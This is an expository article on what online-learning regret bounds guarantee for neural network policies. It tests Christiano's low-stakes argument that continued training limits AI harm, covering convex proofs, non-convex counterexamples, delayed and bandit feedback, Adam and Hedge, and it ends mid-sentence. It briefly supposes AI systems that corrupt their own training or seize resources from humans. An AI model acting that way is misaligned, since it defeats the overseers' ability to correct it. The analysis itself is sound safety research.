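# What online-learning regret bounds guarantee for neural network policies

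## Regret and the argument that continued training limits harm

Online learning theory studies algorithms that make a sequence of decisions and learn from each one before making the next. Its central quantity is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight. A policy maps each input to an action, or to probabilities over actions, and a loss is a number that scores how bad an action was. A regret bound is a theorem that limits how large regret can be. This limit usually grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the limit on average regret per decision approaches zero.

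In the textbook *Online Learning*, Orabona (2019) traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed judging a decision by how far it falls short of the best one for the actual state of the world. The word "regret" seems to come from John Milnor, and Savage disliked it as "charged with emotion". In 1957 James Hannan applied the idea to repeated games and gave a randomized algorithm whose expected average regret approaches zero.

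Some AI safety researchers now cite regret bounds to argue that continued training limits harm. A neural network in use will receive inputs unlike those it saw in training, and it may behave badly on them. They argue that if its developers keep training it on the inputs it receives, a regret bound (or something close to one) ensures that the total harm stays small. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave this argument its usual form in 2021. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on it for the deployment stage of its case that an AI research agent is safe.

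### The protocol and the identity

In the setting that matters here, the policy is a neural network with given weights, and the protocol runs for T steps. At each step t:

1. An input arrives, for instance a user's request.
2. The network, with its current weights wₜ, produces an action.
3. The action incurs a loss, and the learner gets some feedback about it.
4. The learning algorithm uses the feedback to change the weights to wₜ₊₁.

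Online learning has no separate test phase. The algorithm incurs the loss at step t before it can learn from that step. That loss counts in full toward the total, which can therefore represent the harm the system does while it is still learning.

Write ℓₜ(w) for the loss that the policy with weights w would have incurred at step t. A comparator is some fixed policy u against which to measure the learner, and the regret against u is

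Regret(u) = Σₜ ℓₜ(wₜ) − Σₜ ℓₜ(u).

Theorists call an algorithm "no-regret" when this quantity grows more slowly than T for every u in the class. The name is slightly misleading, because total regret can keep rising. If regret is √T, the total rises from 100 after 10,000 steps to 1,000 after a million, while the average per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Regret can also be negative, because the learner can change its policy over time while the comparator stays fixed.

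Moving one term across gives the identity on which everything else rests:

total loss = comparator's total loss + regret.

A regret bound limits only the second term. Online learning makes no assumption about where the inputs and losses come from, and the monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that without such an assumption nobody can say anything meaningful about the cumulative loss itself. The sequence might be impossible to do well on. The theory therefore compares the learner with a class of policies that faced the same sequence.

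Orabona introduces regret with a guessing game. In each round, an adversary (any source of inputs and losses, hostile or not) picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the learner's loss is the squared error. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed guess. The learner guesses the average of all the numbers so far. That average moves by at most about 1/t in round t, so the regret grows only logarithmically and is at most 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, whatever numbers the adversary picks. If the numbers alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 for 1,000 rounds, the best fixed guess is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 per round and 250 in total. The theorem caps the regret at about 32, and on this sequence it is only about 2.4. The learner's total loss is still about 252, because the best fixed guess does almost as badly.

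A learner can have zero regret and still do a lot of harm, because regret compares its loss only with that of the best policy in the class. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 requests and each harmful answer adds 1 to the loss. The class contains two policies, which would have given 900 and 950 harmful answers on these requests. A learner that gives 900 has zero regret. If the class also contained a policy that gives only 10, the learner's regret would be 890, though it would still have given 900 harmful answers.

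A larger class of policies is more likely to contain a good one, but it usually makes the bound weaker. How much weaker depends on the feedback. In his foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi distinguishes a learner that sees the correct answer after each prediction from one that learns only whether its own answer was right. He adds the case of a spam filter, which gets user feedback only on the messages it let through. Christiano's earlier essay, *Online guarantees and AI control*, gives rough growth rates. When the learner can tell after the fact how every policy would have done, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. When it has to try a policy to find out, regret in general grows with the number itself. For a class of 1,000 policies, these factors are about 7 and 1,000, and neural networks with billions of weights form a far larger class.

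A bound on total regret also doesn't restrict when the errors happen. If a learner's regret so far is 1,000 below the bound, it could get its next 1,000 questions wrong while the comparator gets them all right, and still satisfy the bound.

### Why anyone would keep training

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its capabilities on new inputs but directs them at an unintended goal, one that happened to fit the feedback it received in training. In the usual example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a video-game agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the coin lay elsewhere, the agent still navigated competently, but to the wrong place. The reward contained no mistake, since, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, the agent got it if and only if it collected the coin. Continued training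 is the obvious remedy, because accurate feedback on the new inputs penalizes the unintended behavior as it appears and so corrects the policy.

A second case shows the remedy at work, and also what it depends on. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, put an agent in a small grid world where it earned reward by chopping trees. Trees grew back faster the more of them were left, and very slowly once none remained. The agent learned continually, with no resets and no division between training and deployment. At first it was so clumsy that chopping better was always the right lesson. Then it became good at it, cleared nearly every tree in most of its 256 copies of the world, and went through a long stretch of almost no reward. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when few remained, and the forest recovered. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth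 rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct just the same, and no amount of further training could bring them back. The feedback was correct in both versions. (They designed many of their examples to display the failure, so the case is no evidence of how often it happens.)

The coin agent and the tree agent both failed because the inputs changed, and Christiano wanted a guarantee that would cover this problem. *Online guarantees and AI control* compares two ways to state precisely that an AI system predicts well. Under a batch guarantee, a predictor that has trained on enough examples will perform, in expectation, almost as well on a new example from the same distribution as the best fixed predictor in the class. Under an online guarantee, the total quality of the predictions on any sequence will be close to that of the best fixed predictor for that sequence.

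Christiano prefers the online guarantee because it needs no assumption about the distribution of inputs. He calls the batch guarantee "more or less impossible to use rigorously in a realistic scenario", since the data a system meets after training normally differ from its training data. He thinks the online guarantee is almost as easy to attain and far more useful. He also concedes that it describes real algorithms rather poorly, even those designed to have it. It would probably not be enough on its own to control an AI system, he adds, because a predictor's errors could all fall on the decisions that matter.

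An online regret bound still holds when the inputs change, but the learner may do very badly just after the change. The bound only limits how long this can continue before total regret would exceed it. It does not cover inputs that the learner never receives.

### The low-stakes argument

Whether a bad stretch is tolerable depends on how much damage the system can do during it. Christiano (2021) explicitly limits his argument to low-stakes situations, in which no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This condition excludes AI systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from humans. Christiano notes that low-stakes situations can still be dangerous. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small pieces over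 thousands of days, where things could still go badly wrong, one piece at a time, if humans could not understand the pieces.

The formal version has three ingredients. The system receives inputs x[1], …, x[T] and produces outputs y[1], …, y[T].

- U[t](y) is the expected utility if someone makes the system output y at step t and the system is aligned at every later step.
- ρ is the stake per decision, a bound on the difference U[t](y) − U[t](y′) between any two outputs at any step.
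- k is the latency. Developers can afford to train on all data up to step t before the system has to decide at step t + k.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved, where the O notation omits a constant factor. The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it, and the setting counts as low-stakes when ρk is small relative to the total value at stake.

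With ρ = 1, k = 100 and a constant of 1, the bound ρk√T is 10,000 after 10,000 decisions. That equals ρT, the loss if every decision went as badly as possible, so the bound rules nothing out. After a million decisions it is 100,000, a tenth of the worst case. By this formula, the bound is below the worst case only once T exceeds k², which is more than a trillion decisions for a service that makes a million decisions between updates.

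The derivation has to connect the final outcome, which is what people care about, to a regret bound, which concerns a sum of losses at separate steps. Christiano works through the case k = 1 and says he expects larger k to be basically the same. Let M[t] be the model at step t and y[t] the output it samples. Let M*[t] be an aligned model that is competitive with M[t], and y*[t] the output it would have given. With aligned decisions at every step, the expected utility is U[1](y*[1]). The utility that actually results is U[T](y[T]), because no decisions remain after the last step. The shortfall is therefore U[1](y*[1]) − U[T](y[T]).

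The step that does the work is the equation

U[t+1](y*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t]).

On the right, the system gives its actual output at step t and is aligned from then on. On the left, step t has already happened and the system is aligned from step t + 1 on. Both sides describe the same course of events. (If the next input is random, the equation holds in expectation.) Now add up, over all steps, the amount by which the aligned output would have beaten the actual one:

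Σₜ ( U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) ).

The subtracted term at each step cancels the first term of the next, so the sum reduces to U[1](y*[1]) − U[T](y[T]), which is the shortfall. Suppose there are three steps and full alignment is worth 100. The first output lowers the value by 2, to 98, the second is as good as the aligned one, and the third lowers the value by 5, to 93. The per-step differences of 2, 0 and 5 add up to 7, which is the gap between 100 and 93.

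Each term compares two outputs from the same starting point, the situation that the real system has reached, so there is no need to work out what the world would look like if an aligned system had been running all along. U[t] includes the later consequences of an output. If at some step the system could produce an output that gave it control of its own training, the difference in U[t] at that step would be enormous and ρ would have to be enormous too, which is how the low-stakes condition excludes such cases. The training loss must therefore reflect U[t], including those later consequences. If the loss measures only the immediate effect of an output, the per-step differences no longer add up to the difference that people care about.

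### Where the proof stops

Given a perfect objective, developers could train with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which moves the weights a little against the gradient of a sampled loss. Christiano says that the O(ρk√T) bound would follow if the loss were convex in the weights and M* were fixed. A convex loss lies on or above each of its tangents, and the proof uses this property. He says that neural network losses are not convex and that he cannot easily prove a bound of this form for neural networks.

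For networks, he offers a heuristic argument. He argues that if gradient descent fails to find the best weights, the failure hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the natural comparator is the "best learnable model". He adds that any satisfactory alignment scheme must in any case explain why the aligned model is not much harder to find than the unaligned one. The experiments he knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with an online bound, and he said he would revise his view if evidence pointed the other way. The first two points are reasonable if the worry is that safe systems will lose out to unsafe ones. They are less reassuring about total harm because, by the identity, replacing the best policy in the class with the best learnable one can raise the comparator's loss, and no regret bound limits that.

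A separate difficulty is that ordinary regret compares the learner with a single fixed policy, whereas the aligned model M*[t] in the derivation keeps pace with the learner and so changes from step to step. Regret against a changing comparator is called dynamic regret, and *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) defines its most demanding form, in which the comparator is the best policy for each step separately. This form is never smaller than ordinary regret and can be much larger. In the guessing game with alternating numbers, the best guess for each round is the number itself, which has zero loss, so the learner's dynamic regret after 1,000 rounds is its whole loss of 252. An adversary who sees each guess first can force a loss of at least 0.25 per round on any learner, and dynamic regret then grows in proportion to T.

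Christiano's comparator is less extreme than that, since M*[t] only has to be an aligned counterpart of the current model. He gives two reasons for not being concerned. The first is that similar methods yield bounds against the best transformed version of the current model. The second is that a bound against the single most capable aligned model at the end of training would also be enough for his purposes, though he expects it to be somewhat harder to get. He doesn't sketch a proof of either bound.

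He also grants that nobody can compute U[t], because which output was best may depend on facts that become known only years later. So he weakens the goal from doing as well as the aligned model on every possible sequence to doing as well in subjective expectation, and says he does not think this changes the basic picture.

### What has to be true

To get from continued training to limited harm by this route, five things have to hold.

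- The loss must be convex in the weights, or some other property of networks must do the job that convexity does in the proof.
- The class must contain a policy with a low total loss on the sequence that actually occurs. The policy need not be good on every conceivable input, but the learner must be able to compete with it.
- The loss at any one step must have a modest upper limit. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially rely on trying all possible behaviors, which is a poor plan when some errors are beyond recovery.
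- The environment must not react to the policy. In the classical model, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) puts it, actions affect the payoff in the current round and have no effect on later ones. A deployed system changes what its users ask next. Christiano's use of U[t] gets around this only to the extent that the training loss really does include those later effects.
- The loss must measure harm. If the people or systems that give feedback overlook some kind of damage, it appears in neither term of the identity, and a learner can have zero regret and zero recorded loss while doing a great deal of it. The low-stakes setting offers no help here, and Christiano did not mean it to: he introduced it to isolate the problem of finding a good objective.

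## Proofs for convex losses

The standard regret proof uses convexity in only one line. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) introduced online gradient descent, the algorithm that the proof analyzes. It was motivated by problems such as factory and farm production, where a producer must decide what to make before knowing what it will be worth.

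### The derivation

Suppose the allowed weights form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. Let D be the diameter of the set, the largest distance between two of its points. Let gₜ be the gradient of ℓₜ at the current weights wₜ, and let G be an upper limit on the length of these gradients. After step t, the algorithm moves the weights to wₜ − ηgₜ, where η is the step size. If this point lies outside the set, the algorithm projects it, replacing it with the nearest point in the set.

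Orabona proves the bound by following the squared distance from the weights to an arbitrary comparator u. After one step,

‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − ηgₜ − u‖² = ‖wₜ − u‖² − 2η gₜ·(wₜ − u) + η²‖gₜ‖².

The inequality holds because projecting onto a convex set never moves a point further from anything in the set. The rest is the expansion of a square. Rearranging gives

gₜ·(wₜ − u) ≤ (‖wₜ − u‖² − ‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖²)/(2η) + (η/2)‖gₜ‖².

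So far the loss itself has not appeared, only its gradient. The next line brings it in:

ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(u) ≤ gₜ·(wₜ − u).  **(convexity)**

A convex loss lies on or above its tangent at wₜ, so its value at u is at least ℓₜ(wₜ) + gₜ·(u − wₜ), and this is the same statement rearranged. Now combine the two inequalities and add them up over all T steps. Each distance that one step subtracts, the next step adds back, so only the first and last distances remain. Dropping the last one, which only helps, leaves

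Regret(u) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

Increasing the step size η decreases the first term and increases the second. The two terms are equal at η = D/(G√T), where each is DG√T/2, so the regret is at most DG√T.

Whenever the learner does much worse than u, gₜ·(wₜ − u) is large, so the step moves the weights closer to u, apart from the small η² term. The weights start at most D from u, so this cannot keep happening.

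### The same proof on a loss that is not convex

A rectifier, a common building block of neural networks, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network has one rectifier and one weight w between −1 and 1, and the input and correct output are both 1 at every step. The network outputs max(0, w), and its squared error is (max(0, w) − 1)².

If the weight starts at −1 and the comparator is u = 1, the learner's loss is 1 and the comparator's is 0, so the left side of the convexity inequality is 1. A small change in the weight leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is 0, which makes the right side 0. The inequality fails because it would require 1 ≤ 0.

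The rest of the proof still holds. It shows that the sum of gₜ·(wₜ − u) stays below DG√T, and here the sum is exactly zero. But without convexity, a bound on that sum doesn't bound the regret. The weight never moves, and the learner loses 1 at every step. With D = 2 and G = 2, the formula would cap regret at 400 after 10,000 steps, but the actual regret is 10,000.

### How much the bound promises

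With diameter D = 100, G = 1 and T = 1,000,000 steps, the regret bound is 100 × 1 × 1,000 = 100,000, or 0.1 per step. If the loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 otherwise, the learner may take up to 100,000 more harmful actions than the comparator. Lowering the bound to 0.001 per step requires T = 10¹⁰. A diameter of 100 isn't especially large for a network. If each of a billion weights can move by 0.01 up or down from its starting value, D is about 632.

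The best step size depends on D, G and T, which developers may not know. Zinkevich's original theorem, which *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) restates, uses the step size 1/√t, which requires none of them. Its bound is D²√T/2 + (√T − 1/2)G², or about five million in the example, fifty times the bound with the best step size. The *Lecture Notes* (2019) on optimization for machine learning use D/(G√t), which requires D and G but not T, and prove a bound of 3DG√T, or 300,000.

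The limit on the weights also matters, but Orabona points out that most machine learning applications don't have one. In his example without a limit, the loss is −w for the first half of the steps and w for the second half, and the step size shrinks as 1/√t with no projection. The weight drifts far in one direction during the first half, and by the second half the steps are too small to bring it back in time. After a million steps the regret against w = 0 is at least 40 million, though no loss has a slope steeper than 1. A constant step size avoids this failure. The bound then holds without a limit on the weights, as long as the gradients are bounded, and D²/(2η) becomes ‖w₁ − u‖²/(2η). For a network that has already been trained, the bound therefore depends on the distance from its current weights to those of a good policy, which nobody knows in advance.

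No algorithm can improve on the √T rate in general. Orabona shows that for any deterministic learner, some sequence of linear losses makes its regret at least (√2/4)DG√T, or about 35,000 in the example. The same limit applies to the expected regret of randomized learners. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves the same rate for weights in a high-dimensional cube.

A lower bound on regret can be proved with coin flips. Let a single weight w lie between −50 and 50, and let a fair coin decide at each step whether the loss is w or −w. The learner's expected loss is zero whatever it does. After a million flips, the numbers of heads and tails differ by about 800 on average, so the better endpoint has a total loss of about −40,000. The learner's expected regret is therefore about 40,000, entirely because the comparator is the endpoint that happened to suit the flips.

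This is a worst case, and easier sequences allow better bounds. The guessing game had logarithmic regret because its squared loss curves upward everywhere. Orabona also presents a rule that sets the step size from the gradients seen so far, which gives a bound of about √2·D times the square root of the sum of squared gradient lengths. If only 10,000 of the million steps produce a nonzero gradient, each of length 1, the bound is about 14,000. Such a bound would benefit a system that already behaves well on most inputs, if its loss were convex.

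### Convex in the output, not in the weights

Developers usually train networks with losses that are convex in the network's output, such as squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (Balduzzi, McWilliams and Butler-Yeoman, 2017) notes that cross-entropy isn't convex in the network's parameters. Convexity in the output doesn't help the proof, because online gradient descent updates the parameters.

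Even a network with two weights can have a loss that is not convex in those weights. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a and then by b, so that for an input of 1 it outputs ab. If the correct output is 1, the squared error is (ab − 1)². The loss is zero at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but it is 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0). If the loss were convex, its value at the midpoint would be at most the average of its values at the two ends. The cross-entropy loss ln(1 + e^(−ab)) also fails this test, since it is about 0.02 at (2, 2) and (−2, −2) but 0.69 at their midpoint. In both cases the gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so gradient descent that starts there never changes the weights.

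Larger networks have many instances of this problem. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. Averaging the original and swapped lists makes the two units identical. If the task requires the units to compute different things, the averaged network performs worse than either one. Very wide networks are a partial exception, because their outputs are almost linear in the weights near the starting values.

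Balduzzi and colleagues look for a convex problem inside ordinary training. At each step they replace the network with its linear approximation around the current weights. A loss that is convex in the output is then convex in the weights as well, and this "Taylor loss" has the same value and the same gradient at wₜ as the real one. Gradient descent on the network is therefore also gradient descent on the Taylor losses, and the standard proof applies. If the gradients and the distances between weights are bounded, the network's average loss over N steps is at most

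(average Taylor loss of the best fixed weights) + O(1/√N).

The comparator in this bound is too weak for the harm argument, although the term on the left is the real network's loss. The comparator is the best fixed set of weights for the linear approximations that training passed through, so its loss may be high even when other weights would give the same network zero loss. In the rectifier example, the linear approximation at w = −1 is the constant zero. Every choice of weights then has a Taylor loss of 1, so the learner has no regret even though it is wrong at every step. Balduzzi and colleagues discuss a similar case, very deep networks that learn nothing because no gradient gets through, and acknowledge that their theorem holds there too. They also argue that nobody can prove a general bound against the best weights, since networks sometimes settle in bad local optima.

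In experiments on two small image networks, one trained to reconstruct handwritten digits and the other to classify photographs, this regret grew as √N with each of the three optimizers tested, consistent with the theorem. But both networks trained on samples from a fixed dataset, so the result provides little evidence about how good the comparator would be when inputs shift.

### When the feedback arrives late

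The derivation assumes that the learner updates after every decision, whereas Christiano's target of ρk√T allows for a latency of k decisions. A better rate is possible for convex losses. Orabona gives the optimal rate as √(kT) in this notation and credits Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002) with the first proof.

Their method runs k copies of the learner in turn. With k = 100, the first copy makes decisions 1, 101, 201 and so on, and it receives the feedback from each decision before making its next. Each copy makes T/k decisions and has a regret of at most DG√(T/k), so the total regret of the k copies is at most DG√(kT). Running a million copies of a large network would be impractical, but a single learner that applies each gradient late achieves the same rate with a smaller step size. So does a learner that waits for k decisions and then takes one step on their summed loss.

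| | k√T | √(kT) |
|---|---|---|
| Value at k = 100, T = 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Falls below T once T exceeds | k² | k |
| That threshold for k = 1,000,000 | 10¹² | 10⁶ |

Christiano's target is therefore more lenient than it has to be, and latency is less of an obstacle in the convex theory than his formula suggests. But both expressions omit a constant, which is DG in the standard bound. With D = 100, G = 1 and a largest possible loss of 1 per decision, the bound falls below the worst case only when T exceeds 10,000k. A service with a million decisions between updates would need more than ten billion decisions to reach that point.

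### When the comparator moves

Christiano's derivation compares the learner with an aligned model that changes over time, so it needs a bound on dynamic regret. Let u₁, …, u_T be the aligned model's weights at each step. Their path length P is the sum of the distances ‖uₜ₊₁ − uₜ‖ between consecutive weights.

The first part of the proof survives, because the one-step inequality holds for any u, including a new one each time. The cancellation no longer works exactly. Step t leaves behind the distance from wₜ₊₁ to uₜ, but step t + 1 starts with the distance from wₜ₊₁ to uₜ₊₁. The squares of these distances differ by at most 2D‖uₜ₊₁ − uₜ‖. Dividing by 2η and adding up gives an extra DP/η, so

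dynamic regret ≤ (D² + 2DP)/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

If the developers knew P, they could choose η to make this G√(T(D² + 2DP)). If they keep the step size for a fixed comparator, they get DG√T + GP√T instead. For D = 100, G = 1 and a million steps, the two bounds are:

| Path length P | Step size chosen for P | Step size for a fixed comparator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 173,000 | 200,000 |
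| 1,000 | 458,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,418,000 | 10,100,000 |

When no loss exceeds 1, a bound above a million is useless here. In the last row, the comparator moves 0.01 per step, one ten-thousandth of the diameter. If it keeps moving at that rate, P grows with T, so the average bound stays above about 1.4 no matter how large T is.

Developers don't know P in advance, but an algorithm called ADER comes close to the values in the middle column without it. ADER runs several learners with different step sizes, 13 of them for a million steps, and gives more weight to those that do best. It outputs a weighted average of the learners' parameters. The proof uses convexity a second time to show that the loss of this average is no higher than the weighted average of the learners' losses. This step can fail badly for neural networks, as the example of the exchanged hidden units shows.

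Even with convex losses, bounds that depend on path length work poorly for Christiano's comparator. Suppose the aligned model stays at a fixed offset from the learner in weight space, so that it moves whenever the learner does. The learner can move by up to ηG per step, so P can be as large as ηGT. The bound then has a term of DGT, which is the largest the regret could be. Dynamic regret therefore gives no guarantee against a comparator that moves with a fast-moving learner. Christiano suggests comparing the learner with a fixed transformation of itself, which would avoid path length but needs a separate proof.

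### When the learner sees the result of one action only

A learner has to know how bad each possible action would have been to compute the gradient of its expected loss, but a deployed system usually observes only the loss of the action it took. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) extends gradient descent to the case where the learner sees only the loss at the point it chose. The proof works with noisy gradients, provided they are correct on average.

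With this kind of noise, the average of the estimated gₜ·(wₜ − u) still equals the true value, because the learner fixes wₜ before it samples an action. The bound above therefore holds for the expected regret against a comparator chosen in advance. The only change is that the average squared length of the gradient estimate, which can be very large, replaces G².

Suppose the weights are the probabilities of the actions. The expected loss is then linear in the weights, and therefore convex. Suppose also that one rarely tried action has a loss of −1 and the rest have a loss of 0. To estimate that action's loss correctly on average, the learner divides the observed loss by the action's probability. If it tries the action 1% of the time, the estimate is −100 on those occasions and 0 otherwise. The estimate averages −1, the true loss, but its average square is 100, which makes the regret bound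 ten times larger. At a probability of one in a million, the bound is a thousand times larger.

Developers can prevent this by making the learner try every action with some minimum probability. With 1,000 actions and a minimum of 0.0001 each, the learner explores in about a tenth of its decisions. Some of the actions it tries while exploring will be harmful. Christiano's definition of U[t] also assumes that the system sometimes acts at random.

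Networks normally compute a score for each action and turn the scores into probabilities with an exponential function. Developers can then estimate the gradient of the expected loss by multiplying the observed loss by the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability. The estimated gradient with respect to the scores stays moderate even for rare actions. But the expected loss is no longer convex, even as a function of the scores.

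If a system chooses between a good action with loss 0 and a bad one with loss 1, and w is the good action's score minus the bad one's, its expected loss is 1/(1 + e^w). At w = −10 it chooses the good action about once in 22,000 decisions. For a comparator at w = 10, the convexity inequality would require 0.9999 ≤ 0.0009, which is false. The gradient is so small that a learner with exact gradients and a step size of 0.1 needs about 220,000 steps to reach even odds, and its loss is close to 1 for nearly all of that time. If the learner is told which action was right, it can train with cross-entropy, whose gradient at w = −10 is close to its maximum. Whether the loss is convex in the output can therefore depend on whether the learner is told the right action or only the loss of the action it took.

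### Proofs for Adam

Developers often train networks with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. Kingma and Ba published a no-regret theorem along with the algorithm in 2015. As Balduzzi and colleagues restate it, the theorem assumes convex losses, bounded gradients and a bounded distance between any two sets of weights the algorithm visits. The proof was incorrect, but even a correct proof would not have covered networks, because their losses are not convex in the weights.

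In 2018 Reddi and others found an error in the convergence proof for the Adam optimizer. Orabona cites this as a warning that, without a correct proof, nobody may notice that an algorithm fails on particular sequences of losses. He adds that tests on standard datasets don't reveal such failures, because the datasets aren't adversarial.

Adam can fail on a problem with a single weight w between −1 and 1 and losses that repeat in the order 3w, −w, −w. The losses add up to w over a full cycle, so the best fixed weight is −1. In this example, Adam runs without momentum, and its running average of squared gradients keeps only a tenth of its old value at each step, a much shorter memory than developers normally use. The gradient of 3 raises that average at once, so Adam divides the gradient by a large number and moves the weight down by only 1.05 times the learning rate. Adam divides the two gradients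 of −1 by smaller numbers, which moves the weight up by 0.76 and then 0.97 times the learning rate. The weight therefore drifts to +1, the worst possible value, and regret grows by about 2 in every cycle. Because the losses are all linear, ordinary online gradient descent would have avoided this failure.

Balduzzi and colleagues list Adam among the algorithms to which their Taylor result applies. The Adam case no longer has a proof, but the result for plain gradient descent is unaffected. Newer optimizers have their own regret proofs, which still assume convexity. *StoSignSGD* (2026), which presents an optimizer for training large language models, proves a regret bound and a lower bound that matches it up to a constant, both within online convex optimization.

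## Proofs that count policies instead of assuming convexity

A learner that can score every policy in a finite class does not need a convex loss. The proofs for this case use only the number of policies, N, and not how the loss depends on the weights. They also apply to neural networks, which have finitely many possible weight settings because a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits.

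### One policy that is always right

Suppose every decision is a yes or a no, the learner sees the right answer afterward, and one of the N policies is right at every step. Theorists call this the realizable case. The Halving algorithm keeps a list of the policies that have made no mistakes so far and answers as the majority of them would. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of the listed policies were wrong too, and it strikes them off. After M mistakes the list has at most N/2^M entries. The perfect policy always stays on it, so N/2^M is at least 1, and

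M ≤ log₂ N.

With 1,000 policies, the learner makes at most 9 mistakes, and with a million, at most 19, however long the deployment lasts. Under realizability, the comparator's loss is zero, so this bounds total loss as well as regret. But if the best policy makes a single mistake, Halving permanently removes it and can end up with no policies left.

### No policy that is always right

In the agnostic case, where every policy may err, a learner has to choose at random. Suppose the class contains only "always yes" and "always no". If the adversary can predict the learner's next answer, it can declare that answer wrong every time. The learner then makes T mistakes in T rounds, while one of the two policies makes at most T/2.

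The Hedge algorithm, or multiplicative weights, starts by giving every policy a weight of 1. At each step it picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight and follows it. It then multiplies each policy's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that policy's loss at this step, a number between 0 and 1, and η sets how fast the weights change. The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at N, the number of policies.

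- The total can't fall below the best policy's own weight. If that policy's total loss is L*, the final total is at least e^(−ηL*).
- Each step multiplies the total by the average of e^(−ηℓ) over the learner's random choice. By a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma), this average is at most e^(η²/8) times e^(−η × expected loss). If the learner's expected total loss is L, the final total is at most N e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

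Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and the choice η = √(8 ln N / T) turns the right side into √((T/2) ln N). With 1,000 policies and a million steps, expected regret is at most about 1,860, or 0.002 per step.

The bound now includes the best policy's loss, L*, again, and no theorem about the learner limits it. Still, a small failure of realizability weakens the bound only a little. Slightly changing the second step of the proof gives L ≤ (ηL* + ln N)/(1 − e^(−η)), which is 1.58 (L* + ln N) at η = 1. If the best of 1,000 policies makes 10 mistakes, the learner makes at most 27 in expectation, however long the deployment lasts.

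Hedge adapts slowly when the inputs change. Suppose policy A is right and policy B wrong for a million steps, and then B is right and A wrong. B's weight has shrunk so far that it takes another million steps to catch up, and the learner errs on nearly all of them. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) uses a variant that adds a small share of the total weight to every policy at each step. This keeps regret low on every stretch of the sequence, not only over the whole. In the example, with the learning rate η tuned for two million steps, B then catches up in about 5,000 steps.

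### When the learner sees one loss only

Hedge needs the loss of every policy at every step, which a deployed system usually can't observe. Exp3 (exponential weights for exploration and exploitation) runs Hedge on estimated losses. It divides the observed loss by the probability of the choice it made, as in the gradient example with the rarely tried action, and assigns zero to every other choice.

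The estimates can again be huge, but their effect on the bound is limited because the proof multiplies each squared estimate by the same small probability that made the estimate large. The result is at most 1 per policy, so at most N per step, and the regret bound becomes √(2TN ln N). For 1,000 policies and a million steps, the bound is about 118,000, compared to 1,860 with full feedback. Bringing the bound on average regret down to 0.01 takes 35,000 steps with full feedback and 138 million without it.

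Hazan and Koren use nearly the same technique to save computing time. Their learner looks up the loss of one random policy per step and multiplies it by N. Each update is very fast, but the regret grows from √T to √(NT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

The factor of N is too pessimistic when many policies would have taken the same action, because one observed loss then shows how all of them would have done. With K possible actions, a related algorithm (Exp4) has a regret of at most √(2TK ln N). K is small for a system that picks one of ten actions, but it is about 10⁴⁷⁰ for a language model that writes replies of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

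### A network as a list of policies

A network with 10⁹ weights of 16 bits each has N = 2^(1.6 × 10¹⁰) possible settings, so ln N is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. If one setting is always right, Halving makes at most 16 billion mistakes, one for each bit. Without that assumption, Hedge's bound exceeds the worst possible regret until T passes about 5.5 × 10⁹, and it guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 only after about 5.5 × 10¹³ steps. A service that handles a billion requests a day would reach the first threshold in about six days and the second in about 150 years.

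The count includes many settings that compute the same function, but removing these duplicates barely reduces ln N. Counting all orderings of the hidden units in a layer of 4,096 as one lowers ln N by about 30,000. For a hundred such layers, the reduction is about 3 million out of 11 billion.

Unequal starting weights could help far more. If the comparator starts with a share p of the total weight, ln(1/p) replaces ln N in the proof. A developer who could put a share of e^(−1,000,000) on a good policy would have a useful bound after 500,000 steps. This is the counting equivalent of starting gradient descent close to a good policy, and it has the same drawback that nobody knows in advance where the good policies are.

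Nobody could run Hedge on this list anyway. It would have to update 2^(1.6 × 10¹⁰) weights after every request.

### Infinitely many policies

Theorists usually treat weights as real numbers, which makes N infinite. Even a very simple infinite class can then be impossible to learn. Consider policies on the line from 0 to 1, each with a threshold θ, that answer yes when the input is at least θ. The adversary plays a binary search:

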